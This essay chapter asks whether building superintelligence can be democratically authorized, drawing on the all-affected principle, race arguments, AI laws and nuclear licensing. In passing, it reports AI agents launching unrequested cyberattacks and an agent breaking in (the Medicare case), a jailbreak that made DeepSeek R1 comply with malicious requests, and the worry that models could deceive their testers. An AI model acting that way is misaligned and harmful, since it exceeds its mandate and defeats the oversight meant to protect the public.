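Fung and Gray (2024) introduce the problem in *The All-Affected Principle* with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. The novel's American government is too dysfunctional to notice, but Fung and Gray ask readers to imagine a well-run United States whose people expected to gain and fully supported him. They then ask whether people in the countries left worse off would have any right to a say.

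The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, including people in other countries. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but noted that it might support a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in American elections.

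In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the all-affected-interests principle has to cover everyone a decision might affect. A decision's actual effects depend on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes, so those effects can't be used to decide who gets a vote. For example, Kenyans would face a risk from an American superintelligence only if Congress didn't ban it. If the right to vote depended on actual effects, they would gain it only after Congress had approved the superintelligence, which would be absurd.

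Superintelligence fits the Roman maxim better than geoengineering does, since extinction would touch everyone in nearly the same way. This also simplifies the dispute over how much each vote should count. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects their interests. Another rule gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions as they like. If everyone stands to lose their life, the first rule gives everyone a roughly equal vote. Americans would then cast about 4% of the votes and the Chinese about 17%, so neither country could come close to approving the project alone.

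The principle would not necessarily protect people who refuse the risk. A world majority could approve superintelligence over the objections of most Americans, and India and China alone have more than a third of the world's people. Any limits on what a national majority may do to a minority would also have to apply to a global majority.

Future people are also affected. They cannot vote, but Fung and Gray point out that influence can take weaker forms than voting, such as a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people who have no part in making them. A trustee could carry out this review on behalf of later generations, though nobody could be sure that she had judged their wishes correctly.

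### Whether a lethal risk subjects people to a decision

Other philosophers think the all-affected principle is too broad and prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people a decision binds or coerces. On this view, citizens have a right to vote because the state forces them to obey its laws, but a foreigner who loses money when the state changes its interest rates has no such right.

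The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks even this narrower principle reaches beyond national borders. He argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion* that border laws threaten force against foreigners as well as citizens, so both should be able to take part in making them. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (Abizadeh, 2012), he concludes that the demos, the people entitled to rule themselves together, is "in principle unbounded".

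James, in *Legitimidade democrática e fronteiras coercivamente impostas*, divides Abizadeh's argument about borders into three premises and disputes all of them. The premises are a commitment to individual autonomy, the claim that coercion needs democratic approval, and the claim that border laws coerce every foreigner. The third premise is the easiest to doubt. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, replied in 2010 that a border guard who turns someone away closes one option but leaves that person free to choose among others, whereas coercion forces a person to do a particular thing.

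By Miller's definition, an American decision to build superintelligence would not coerce the nurse in Lagos, because it would not order her to do anything or threaten her if she refused. A man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour plainly wrongs him, but does not coerce him either. Someone who bases the right to vote on being subject to commands and punishments can therefore say that exposing people to a risk of death violates their right to safety without entitling them to a vote.

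But subjection matters because it puts people in someone else's power. Defenders of the all-subjected principle say that a vote protects people's autonomy against those who could dominate them. A government that can expose a woman to a risk of death she cannot avoid has at least as much power over her as one that can fine her for a parking offence. Sean Gray argues that influence should follow such power so that people can resist domination. If his account of what makes subjection objectionable is right, a severe and inescapable risk should count as subjection even if no one issues an order.

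Two features of AI development bring foreigners within even a strict reading of the principle. First, if a state or an AI system used superintelligence to rule the world, everyone would be subject to its rule, so a decision to build superintelligence would risk imposing a government on people who had no part in choosing it. Second, American policy already binds foreigners. US export controls apply to some chips that foreign companies make abroad using American technology. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024) gives older examples, such as laws that let a state prosecute people who counterfeit its currency anywhere in the world. These laws are a reason to give foreigners a say over the laws themselves, but a further argument is needed to give them a say over what American companies build at home.

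### Keeping the decision national

Miller would leave most democratic decisions with existing states. He argues that people with a great deal at stake in a decision are entitled to fair consideration, but not always to a vote. For example, job applicants have more at stake in a hiring decision than anyone on the selection committee, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee.

He also thinks democracy works best in a stable group that decides many things together. Someone who loses on schools may win on taxes, so over time each member has a real chance to influence decisions. Members who feel some solidarity will also avoid policies that others could not live with. A world electorate assembled to decide one question about AI would have neither advantage.

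Miller separates who may take part in a decision from where it applies and what it may cover. If a country's decisions affect people outside its borders, one remedy is to let more people vote and another is to take the decision off the national agenda. He prefers the second for laws that reach too far abroad, and thinks states should mostly replace such laws with reciprocal arrangements. So even if Americans think about everyone else, it doesn't follow that they may decide about superintelligence by themselves.

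That remedy would be severe if applied to superintelligence. The United States could regulate AI whose dangers were confined to its own territory, but it could not use a domestic vote to impose a serious risk of death on Nigerians. The same would be true of China. Either country would need the agreement of other states, given on behalf of their own citizens.

International law has long recognised a duty of this kind. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this sort in another. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and set limits on the smelter's operations. Goodin suggests compensation under international law as a fallback if a global franchise proves impossible, but compensation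 is much better suited to crop damage than to extinction.

States often impose lesser risks on their neighbours. Sweden opened a nuclear power station at Barsebäck in 1975, about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. Danes had no vote on it, but their government pressed for its closure for many years, and Sweden shut its two reactors in 1999 and 2005. A defender of national decision-making can point out that the Danes got what they wanted without a vote. But the first reactor closed more than two decades after the station opened, and other governments might not have that long to object to a dangerous AI system.

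Abizadeh, Goodin and Miller disagree about who should vote, but none of their theories would let the United States or China alone authorize a risk to everyone else. A cruder view, that a state owes nothing to people outside its borders, would allow it. Few philosophers hold that view, and an American who did would have no grounds to complain if a foreign government imposed the same risk on him.

### A world electorate for almost everything

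Goodin accepts that his argument would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. American interest rates affect borrowers in Mexico, and a change in Chinese taste can ruin a vineyard in Australia. If everyone affected in such ways had a right to vote, people would have to vote constantly, and a community could hardly govern itself. Critics treat this result as a refutation of the principle.

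Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to vote on it. Robert Nozick imagined four men who want to marry the same woman. Her decision affects all of them deeply, but holding an election among the five would be outrageous. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, agrees that democracy needs limits on what people may vote about, even if there should ideally be no limit on who may vote. The victim in Russian roulette has a stronger claim to a say than the suitors do, because he may lose his life, while they lose something they had no right to.

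A narrower rule would require a global say only when a decision exposes people to a substantial chance of death or permanent subjugation that they cannot reasonably avoid. Mark Warren, a contributor to Fung and Gray's book, similarly ties the all-affected principle to especially important interests, namely people's ability to develop themselves and govern their own lives. Under the narrower rule, the Mexican borrower has a claim to fair treatment but no vote in Washington. Nuclear war, large-scale geoengineering and experiments that might start a pandemic could qualify, and superintelligence would qualify if the insiders' fears are even roughly right.

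Goodin's preferred institutions would also keep the list short. He proposes adding a tier of government for matters that cross borders and leaving the rest to nations and towns, as in a federal system. Voters in Oslo and Jakarta would decide together about a risk they share, but each city would still run its own buses.

Governments could still dispute whether a risk meets the threshold. A government that wanted to build could claim that the risk was one in a million and that no foreigner needed to agree, while a rival could exaggerate the danger to stop it. The best available check is to judge each developer by its own risk estimates, such as Amodei's 25%, and to use independent estimates where a developer thinks the danger is negligible.

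The objection that poor countries need the benefits of AI, and should not have to wait while rich ones argue about extinction, is a good reason to ask poor countries whether they accept the risk. Many of their people might accept more risk than Europeans would in return for better medicine, and an American decision to refuse superintelligence would also affect them. But they have no vote on the risk or on their share of the benefits, and if a risky project promised them medicine, American or Chinese companies would still control who gets it.

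### Governments their people did not choose

Asking the whole world for consent would mean asking some governments that do not hold free elections. If China's leaders agreed to let an American company build superintelligence, it is doubtful that they would be speaking for the country's roughly 1.4 billion people, who cannot vote them out and may not know what the company fears. If authorization requires officials to be answerable to citizens, the leaders' agreement would not authorize imposing the risk on the Chinese public.

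Leaving China out would serve a Chinese citizen even worse than letting her unelected government represent her. A coalition of democracies has no claim to represent her, and her lack of a vote at home would be a strange reason to expose her to a danger with no representative at all. Fung and Gray note that the all-affected principle can help in imperfect conditions, as when a democrat has to say what kings owe their subjects when kings will go on ruling for a long time. An unelected government can at least bargain for its people's safety, which it usually has an interest in protecting.

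It also matters whether a government is accepting a risk or promising not to impose one. A man who has no authority over his neighbours cannot give a stranger permission to shoot at them, but he can promise not to shoot at them himself. Similarly, an unelected government could make a binding promise not to build superintelligence even if it has no right to accept the danger on its people's behalf. Doubts about Beijing's legitimacy are therefore a much weaker objection to an agreement to stop than to an agreement to proceed. A ban still raises a difficulty, since it may also deny people treatments they need.

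An elected government is restrained largely by the people who can remove it, so being democratic at home does not make it answerable to people elsewhere. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it was administering for the United Nations. Fallout from a test in March 1954 sickened people on Rongelap Atoll. The islanders petitioned the United Nations that year to stop the tests, but they had no vote in American elections, and the tests continued for another four years.

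### If others will build it anyway

Supporters of continued development can argue for it without claiming that anyone has consented to the risk. If one democracy refuses to build superintelligence and a rival builds it instead, people everywhere still face the danger, and it may be greater than if the democracy had built it.

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, where he called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", and that nothing could make them honour a promise to stop. He proposed instead to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could use some of their lead to build more carefully and still finish first.

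Amodei fears tyranny as well as accidents. *2028* (2026) gives Anthropic's fullest account of the threat. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that need. China already uses AI to censor speech and to watch people in Xinjiang. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because it thinks a close race would push both sides to cut corners. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the countries were evenly matched, "basically nothing" would hold either of them back.

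Anthropic also presents evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These results mainly concern misuse. They provide little evidence about which country's companies would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence, and in the Medicare case the agent that broke in was American.

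Whether building reduces the danger depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the democracy builds first, *b* the chance if the rival does, and *q* the chance that the rival builds if the democracy refuses. If whoever finishes first can stop anyone else from creating a further risk, building lowers the overall danger when

*a* < *q* × *b*.

Suppose a democracy's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the rival is 90% likely to build when the democracy refuses, refusing leaves an 18% risk, so building is safer. If refusing would lower the chance of the rival building to 40%, the risk falls to 8% and refusing is safer. If the democracy builds first but the rival still builds its own, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. The race argument therefore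 also requires that the winner be able to make the loser's system safe or prevent it from being built, and no one has explained how the United States would do that to China without a war or an agreement.

A supporter can reasonably raise *b* by counting a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, but *q* may be lower than Amodei assumes. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier partly by smuggling or otherwise obtaining American chips and partly by distillation (training their models on the outputs of better ones). If that's right, an American halt would deprive them of better models to copy. They would probably carry on more slowly, leaving more time to negotiate.

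American efforts to win the AI race may also make China try harder. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. A Chinese official could read Anthropic's plan for a long American lead and conclude that China has to build superintelligence to avoid being at America's mercy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks he has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances.

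Amodei thinks that even democracies should limit how they use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he would have them use it for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". These limits would protect Americans from their own government and people abroad from some abuses, but they wouldn't give people abroad a say over whether to run the risk. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* concludes that, if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governing them cannot be left to one coalition of democracies, and recommends giving the most exposed states a central part in setting standards.

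In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 6 December he went further and supported a pause in frontier development, provided it was global, could be verified by others and included China. He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

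That is a better position than the one Amodei took in January, when he couldn't see how anyone might persuade authoritarian countries to stop. It also makes the race argument conditional, because his reason for continuing would disappear if China agreed to a freeze that inspectors could check.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, before joining Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the principles that describe how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits and thinks Anthropic might cause the disaster or play an important part in it.

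He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. In a note, he adds that ideally no single state or international project would be in that position either, although he is less sure the world could achieve this if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

Carlsmith rejects the claim that medicine and economic growth currently justify the risk. He suggests that even someone who cared only about herself would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may do it anyway, but adds that people can abuse it, for example by saying that since others will build it they want "to be part of the action".

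Carlsmith decided to join Anthropic because he expects it to do more good than harm, though he is less certain of this than he would like. The company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, publish what it finds and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry's prospects when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. His decision concerns what one more employee would change, so it does not depend on the race argument alone.

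Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should stop first, as a participant in a prisoner's dilemma might if it expected others to reason the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. He answers that some competitors say they would continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to stop. He still thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone, and he worries that commercial pressure might prevent it.

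One reader of Carlsmith's post replied that Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative, lobbying for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and all its rivals. Carlsmith supports such restraint but doubts that everyone worried about AI should work only on that. Both may be right, because one researcher taking a job at the company is much easier to justify than the company's whole project, just as a doctor may treat soldiers in a war that their government had no right to start.

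### Necessity without permission

If the race argument succeeds, it gives a country a reason to build but not anyone's authorization to do so. The law draws a similar distinction. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the emergency was not a substitute for the dock owner's permission.

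Necessity justifies an action only if the danger is real, the action does less harm than the alternatives, and the person who relies on necessity did not create the emergency for his own benefit. The AI companies have trouble meeting some of these conditions. They and their investors did a great deal to start this race. Carlsmith cites Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models as an example of how Anthropic's researchers sped up AI development. A government that entered the race late and against its will could appeal to necessity more justifiably than the companies that began it.

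An emergency also justifies only what it requires. Fear of a Chinese lead might justify keeping pace with China, but it would not justify releasing a system early to beat another American company. A country already a year ahead could not use the same fear to justify spending none of that year on safety. Amodei's proposal to use a lead for more careful work is consistent with this limit, provided the companies actually slow down once they have the lead.

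People in other countries may still demand the evidence that a rival is close, ask for a part in setting the limits, and refuse to treat an American vote as their own. A more troubling question is whether they could use force to stop a project that endangered them. In the novel *Termination Shock*, a foreign country sends soldiers to Texas in the name of "climate peacekeeping". Attacking an AI project in a nuclear-armed state could easily cause the deaths the attack was meant to prevent, so even governments with a just complaint would have strong reason to negotiate instead.

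China could make the same race argument as the United States. If each country must build AI because the other is building it, each gives the other an excuse. A nurse in Lagos would then face the risks from both countries' AI without having accepted either. Each excuse depends on the other side's refusal to stop, so a government that relies on it has a duty to find out whether that refusal is real, by offering to stop on terms its rival could accept and verify.

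## Whether existing laws and official approvals amount to authorization

An AI company accused of gambling with other people's lives can reply that it obeys the law, that elected politicians wrote the law, and that critics who want different laws should win an election. This reply works only if some public body has decided that companies may impose the risk. By December 2026, California, New York, the European Union and the White House had all acted on frontier AI, but most of their decisions concerned other questions.

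### Silence, disclosure, conditions and licences

Suppose a company wants to store explosives on the edge of a town. If the town has no rule about explosives, the council has decided nothing, and the company may go ahead only because nobody has stopped it. If the council makes the company publish a list of what it stores, it has decided that residents should know. If it permits up to ten tonnes at least 500 metres from the nearest house, it has accepted the remaining danger, provided it understood that danger when it set those limits. If storage is illegal without a licence, the company has to make its case first, and the council has to decide about this particular company and site.

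Conditions and licences can therefore authorize a risk. A duty to disclose does not authorize anything by itself, although it may give the public the information it needs to decide later. The law's silence is harder to interpret, because free societies generally let people do whatever the law does not forbid. A baker, for example, does not need an act of parliament to open a shop. But that rule works for bakeries partly because courts can deal with harm afterwards, as when a customer falls ill and sues. Legislators who leave a danger to the courts have chosen a way of handling it, but the courts could not function after human extinction.

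In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute over the sale of mobile phones below cost, the California Supreme Court distinguished "not making an activity unlawful" from "making that activity lawful". A legislature's silence does not necessarily mean that it has judged an activity acceptable. Its members may not have heard of the activity, may be unable to agree about it or may have run out of time.

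### California and New York

The lack of a prohibition might be stronger evidence of authorization if a state had considered one and rejected it, and California came close to doing so. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. But in his veto message he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Rejecting one bill on those grounds falls far short of accepting the danger.

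A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the dangers from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

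The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that evades its developer's control, so the legislators did consider loss of control. But it puts human extinction in the same category as an incident that kills 51 people, and the statute specifies what companies must publish about such risks but not how large the risks may be. Each company chooses the thresholds in its own framework and must follow them, but it may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

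New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended law dropped the prohibition. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

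Elected legislators and governors enacted both laws, so there is little to object to in who made the decision. But neither law lets an official stop a model because it is too dangerous, and a process that cannot end in refusal does not authorize the models that go through it. The two states have authorized a reporting system. That system could still inform a later, real decision, because the summaries sent to California contain information that companies would otherwise keep private. However, California exempts those summaries from its public records law, so officials may learn much more than voters do.

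### Who sets the acceptable level of risk in Europe

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments agreed to it in May. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and mitigate its risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

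The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the Act calls for safety measures "proportionate to the risks", and suggests that numerical limits could define this phrase. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. The code gives more detail than the Act but sets no numerical limit. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

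Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before going ahead with a model, a signatory must determine that the risks are acceptable, but it also sets the criteria for acceptability. It defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains why it chose them. The Commission can question the explanation, but it has no numerical threshold of its own to compare the tiers with.

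Under the European code, AI companies do most of the testing and also choose the standard their models must meet. A defender of the code could say that Europe's parliament delegated a technical question, as parliaments often do, because elected members can hardly decide how many questions about dangerous viruses a model may answer correctly. But governments usually set the standard themselves even when they delegate the work of checking it, as they do in aviation. Koessler and colleagues cite an American standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people, but Boeing did not choose the standard.

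The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a democratic authorization of frontier AI. Elected representatives voted for it, its preamble mentions the problem of controlling AI, and officials can keep a model off the European market. But the articles on the most powerful models are a small part of a law mainly about everyday uses such as hiring software and facial recognition, so a vote for it reveals little about how much extinction risk its supporters would accept. A system that a company trains and uses only inside its Californian offices may also never reach the European market, where officials could refuse it, but it could still kill Europeans.

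### Washington and the White House Accord

Congress has passed no law that licenses frontier models or limits the risk they may pose. It has mostly argued about whether states may regulate them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Executive Office of the President's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later proposed that Congress override many of those laws, and it was still a proposal in July 2026.

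If Congress overrode SB 53 and put nothing in its place, California would no longer require disclosures from AI developers. Congress would be deciding which government may regulate AI. Members could vote for the change because they dislike having fifty different sets of state rules, without forming any view of how dangerous AI is.

The administration has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation to oversee the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, though they may decline. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models, which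 was still unpublished, and argued that democracy requires public oversight of the government's own review. Officials who apply unpublished criteria can hardly be acting in citizens' name, since citizens don't know what the officials are checking for.

The most prominent American approval is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Despite the accord's title, Trump did not approve AI far more capable than any human. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that he ordered the government that same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Görgen notes that the order gives the new term the same definition as the old one and contains nothing about risk.

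Under the Accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee oversee the results. These commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

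The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply, and there is no deadline for completing the audit.

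Even a perfect audit would not settle whether the public had authorized the risk. If a company's controls allowed a 5% risk of catastrophe and worked as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that they worked. The report would go to the company's board, and Görgen observes that it would not go to any public authority.

Trump won a national election, and a supporter of the Accord could argue that he therefore speaks for Americans in a way that no chief executive does. But he accepted the companies' promises about controls and did not approve any level of risk. He also made it harder for anyone to refuse. Austin reports that some weeks before the signing, he warned the companies that slowing down could bring criminal and regulatory action against them. The companies had been saying that antitrust law kept them from coordinating on safety, and the Accord encourages them to meet and agree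 on standards. Yet the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them at the time, and its chairman soon joined the president's AI task force. Austin thinks this lets the administration approve the coordination it likes and punish any that would slow development.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a standards body modelled on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A federal agency supervises that organisation, but Austin objects that nobody would supervise the AI companies' standards body.

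### How nuclear regulators decide

Nuclear power is the best-developed example of prior licensing. An American company may not build or run a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed it, and people whose interests are at stake can ask for a hearing and contest the evidence. Regulators sometimes refuse a licence. In January 1984, a licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison a licence to run its nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because the board lacked confidence in the quality of some contractors' work. The company got its licence only after further inspections and hearings.

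Austrian voters also rejected a finished nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf. In a November 1978 referendum, about 50.5% voted against starting it, and it has never run.

Britain also has numerical limits on risk, which grew out of a public argument over the proposed Sizewell B nuclear reactor. An inquiry into the reactor sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety authorities publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable so that the public could discuss them, and they did so in 1988. According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators now treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing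 Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the same upper limit to risks that others impose on the public "in the wider interest of society", a phrase AI companies could also use to describe their work.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. If the risk is exactly 10% and the same every year, the yearly risk *h* satisfies

(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9,

so *h* is about 1.05%. Because everyone would die, this is also each person's own yearly risk.

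| Limit for a nuclear plant | Highest yearly probability | How many times higher 1.05% is |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public, British upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| Accident that kills 100 people or more, British upper limit | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | About 10,000 |
| Prompt death of someone living near the plant, American safety goal | 1 in 2 million | About 20,000 |

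British regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Their rule refers to a hundred deaths, and human extinction would mean about 80 million times as many.

Nuclear engineers base their risk estimates partly on measured failure rates for pumps and valves, and they can check their models against thousands of reactor-years of operation. Hubinger's figure for AI is a judgment about something that has never happened. But to meet the British upper limit, the true risk over ten years would have to be below about 0.1%, so his estimate would have to be at least a hundred times too high. It may be, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia plainly thinks it is. A nuclear regulator faced with such a disagreement would make the applicant show that the plant was safe. Häggström wants the same rule for AI, under which developers would have to show that the risk is small before deploying a model.

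Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about numerical limits because they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict cut-off. They also think a legal limit might tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They would use risk limits mainly to help decide which abilities in a model should trigger extra precautions. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies had promised to define when severe risks would be "intolerable", but they did not appear to have set any limits on the likelihood of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits.

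A licence for AI would also need to come before release, since some of the danger begins during testing. Koessler and colleagues identify the start of a large training run as one of the few decisions that carry most of the risk. A regulator could require a licence for any run above a certain amount of computing power, which Europe already uses to identify models that need extra scrutiny. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but officials can know it before training begins.

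Critics of nuclear regulation say it made reactors so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. Licences for AI could likewise delay useful medicines and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. A legislature that took these drawbacks seriously might tolerate much more risk from AI than from a reactor. It could write a risk of 1% a decade into law if it judged the benefits to be worth it, though no legislature has yet chosen that or any other figure.

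Even the strictest nuclear licence does not rest on individual consent. A neighbour of Sizewell who objected could speak at the inquiry but could not veto the plant. A similar licence for AI would be a democratic authorization, but people who think each person must consent would still reject it.

### Approving models one at a time

A regulator that considered each AI model separately could approve every one and still allow a total risk that it would never have accepted. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the figure in Häggström's warning about accumulating risks, the total risk after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 35th release.

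The risks may well overlap, which would make the total smaller. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current training methods are flawed, in which case each release carries a 4% risk, and that otherwise no release is dangerous. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total after 35 releases is 38%, compared with 51% if the risks were independent. If a flaw would cause a catastrophe either at the first release or not at all, the total remains 2%. Nobody knows how far the real risks overlap, and a regulator who assesses each model separately has little reason to find out. If the risks are independent, keeping the total for 35 releases at 2% means holding each one to about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

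Comparing each model with its predecessor can hide the same increase. Koessler and colleagues mention a type of limit that bars an AI system from raising the likelihood of some harm, such as a costly cybercrime, by more than a fixed number of percentage points. If the limit were one point and each model were compared only with the one before it, twenty lawful releases could together raise the likelihood by 20 points.

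The risks from different companies also add up. Under the Accord, the board committees at OpenAI and Anthropic will each receive reports about their own company's models, but a nurse in Lagos bears the risk from all six signatories. If each signatory kept to the British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year, her yearly risk could still be six times that limit.

An approval on release day also covers a system whose abilities nobody fully knows. Häggström recalls that OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and said the risks needed further research. The company released it anyway, and users kept finding new abilities for months. Häggström also argues that tests lose their value once a model can deceive its testers. A licence for a whole programme, with a cap on total risk and a power to suspend work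 when new evidence appeared, would deal with the accumulation of risk but not the problem of deceptive models.

### Duke Power and the suit against the AI companies

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total damages for a nuclear accident at $560 million. That March, the Atomic Energy Commission had published an estimate that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The cap would have covered only 8% of the property damage, even with nothing paid for deaths. People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts strike down only if it is arbitrary or irrational. He also gave weight to Congress's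 promise to take further action to protect the public after a disaster.

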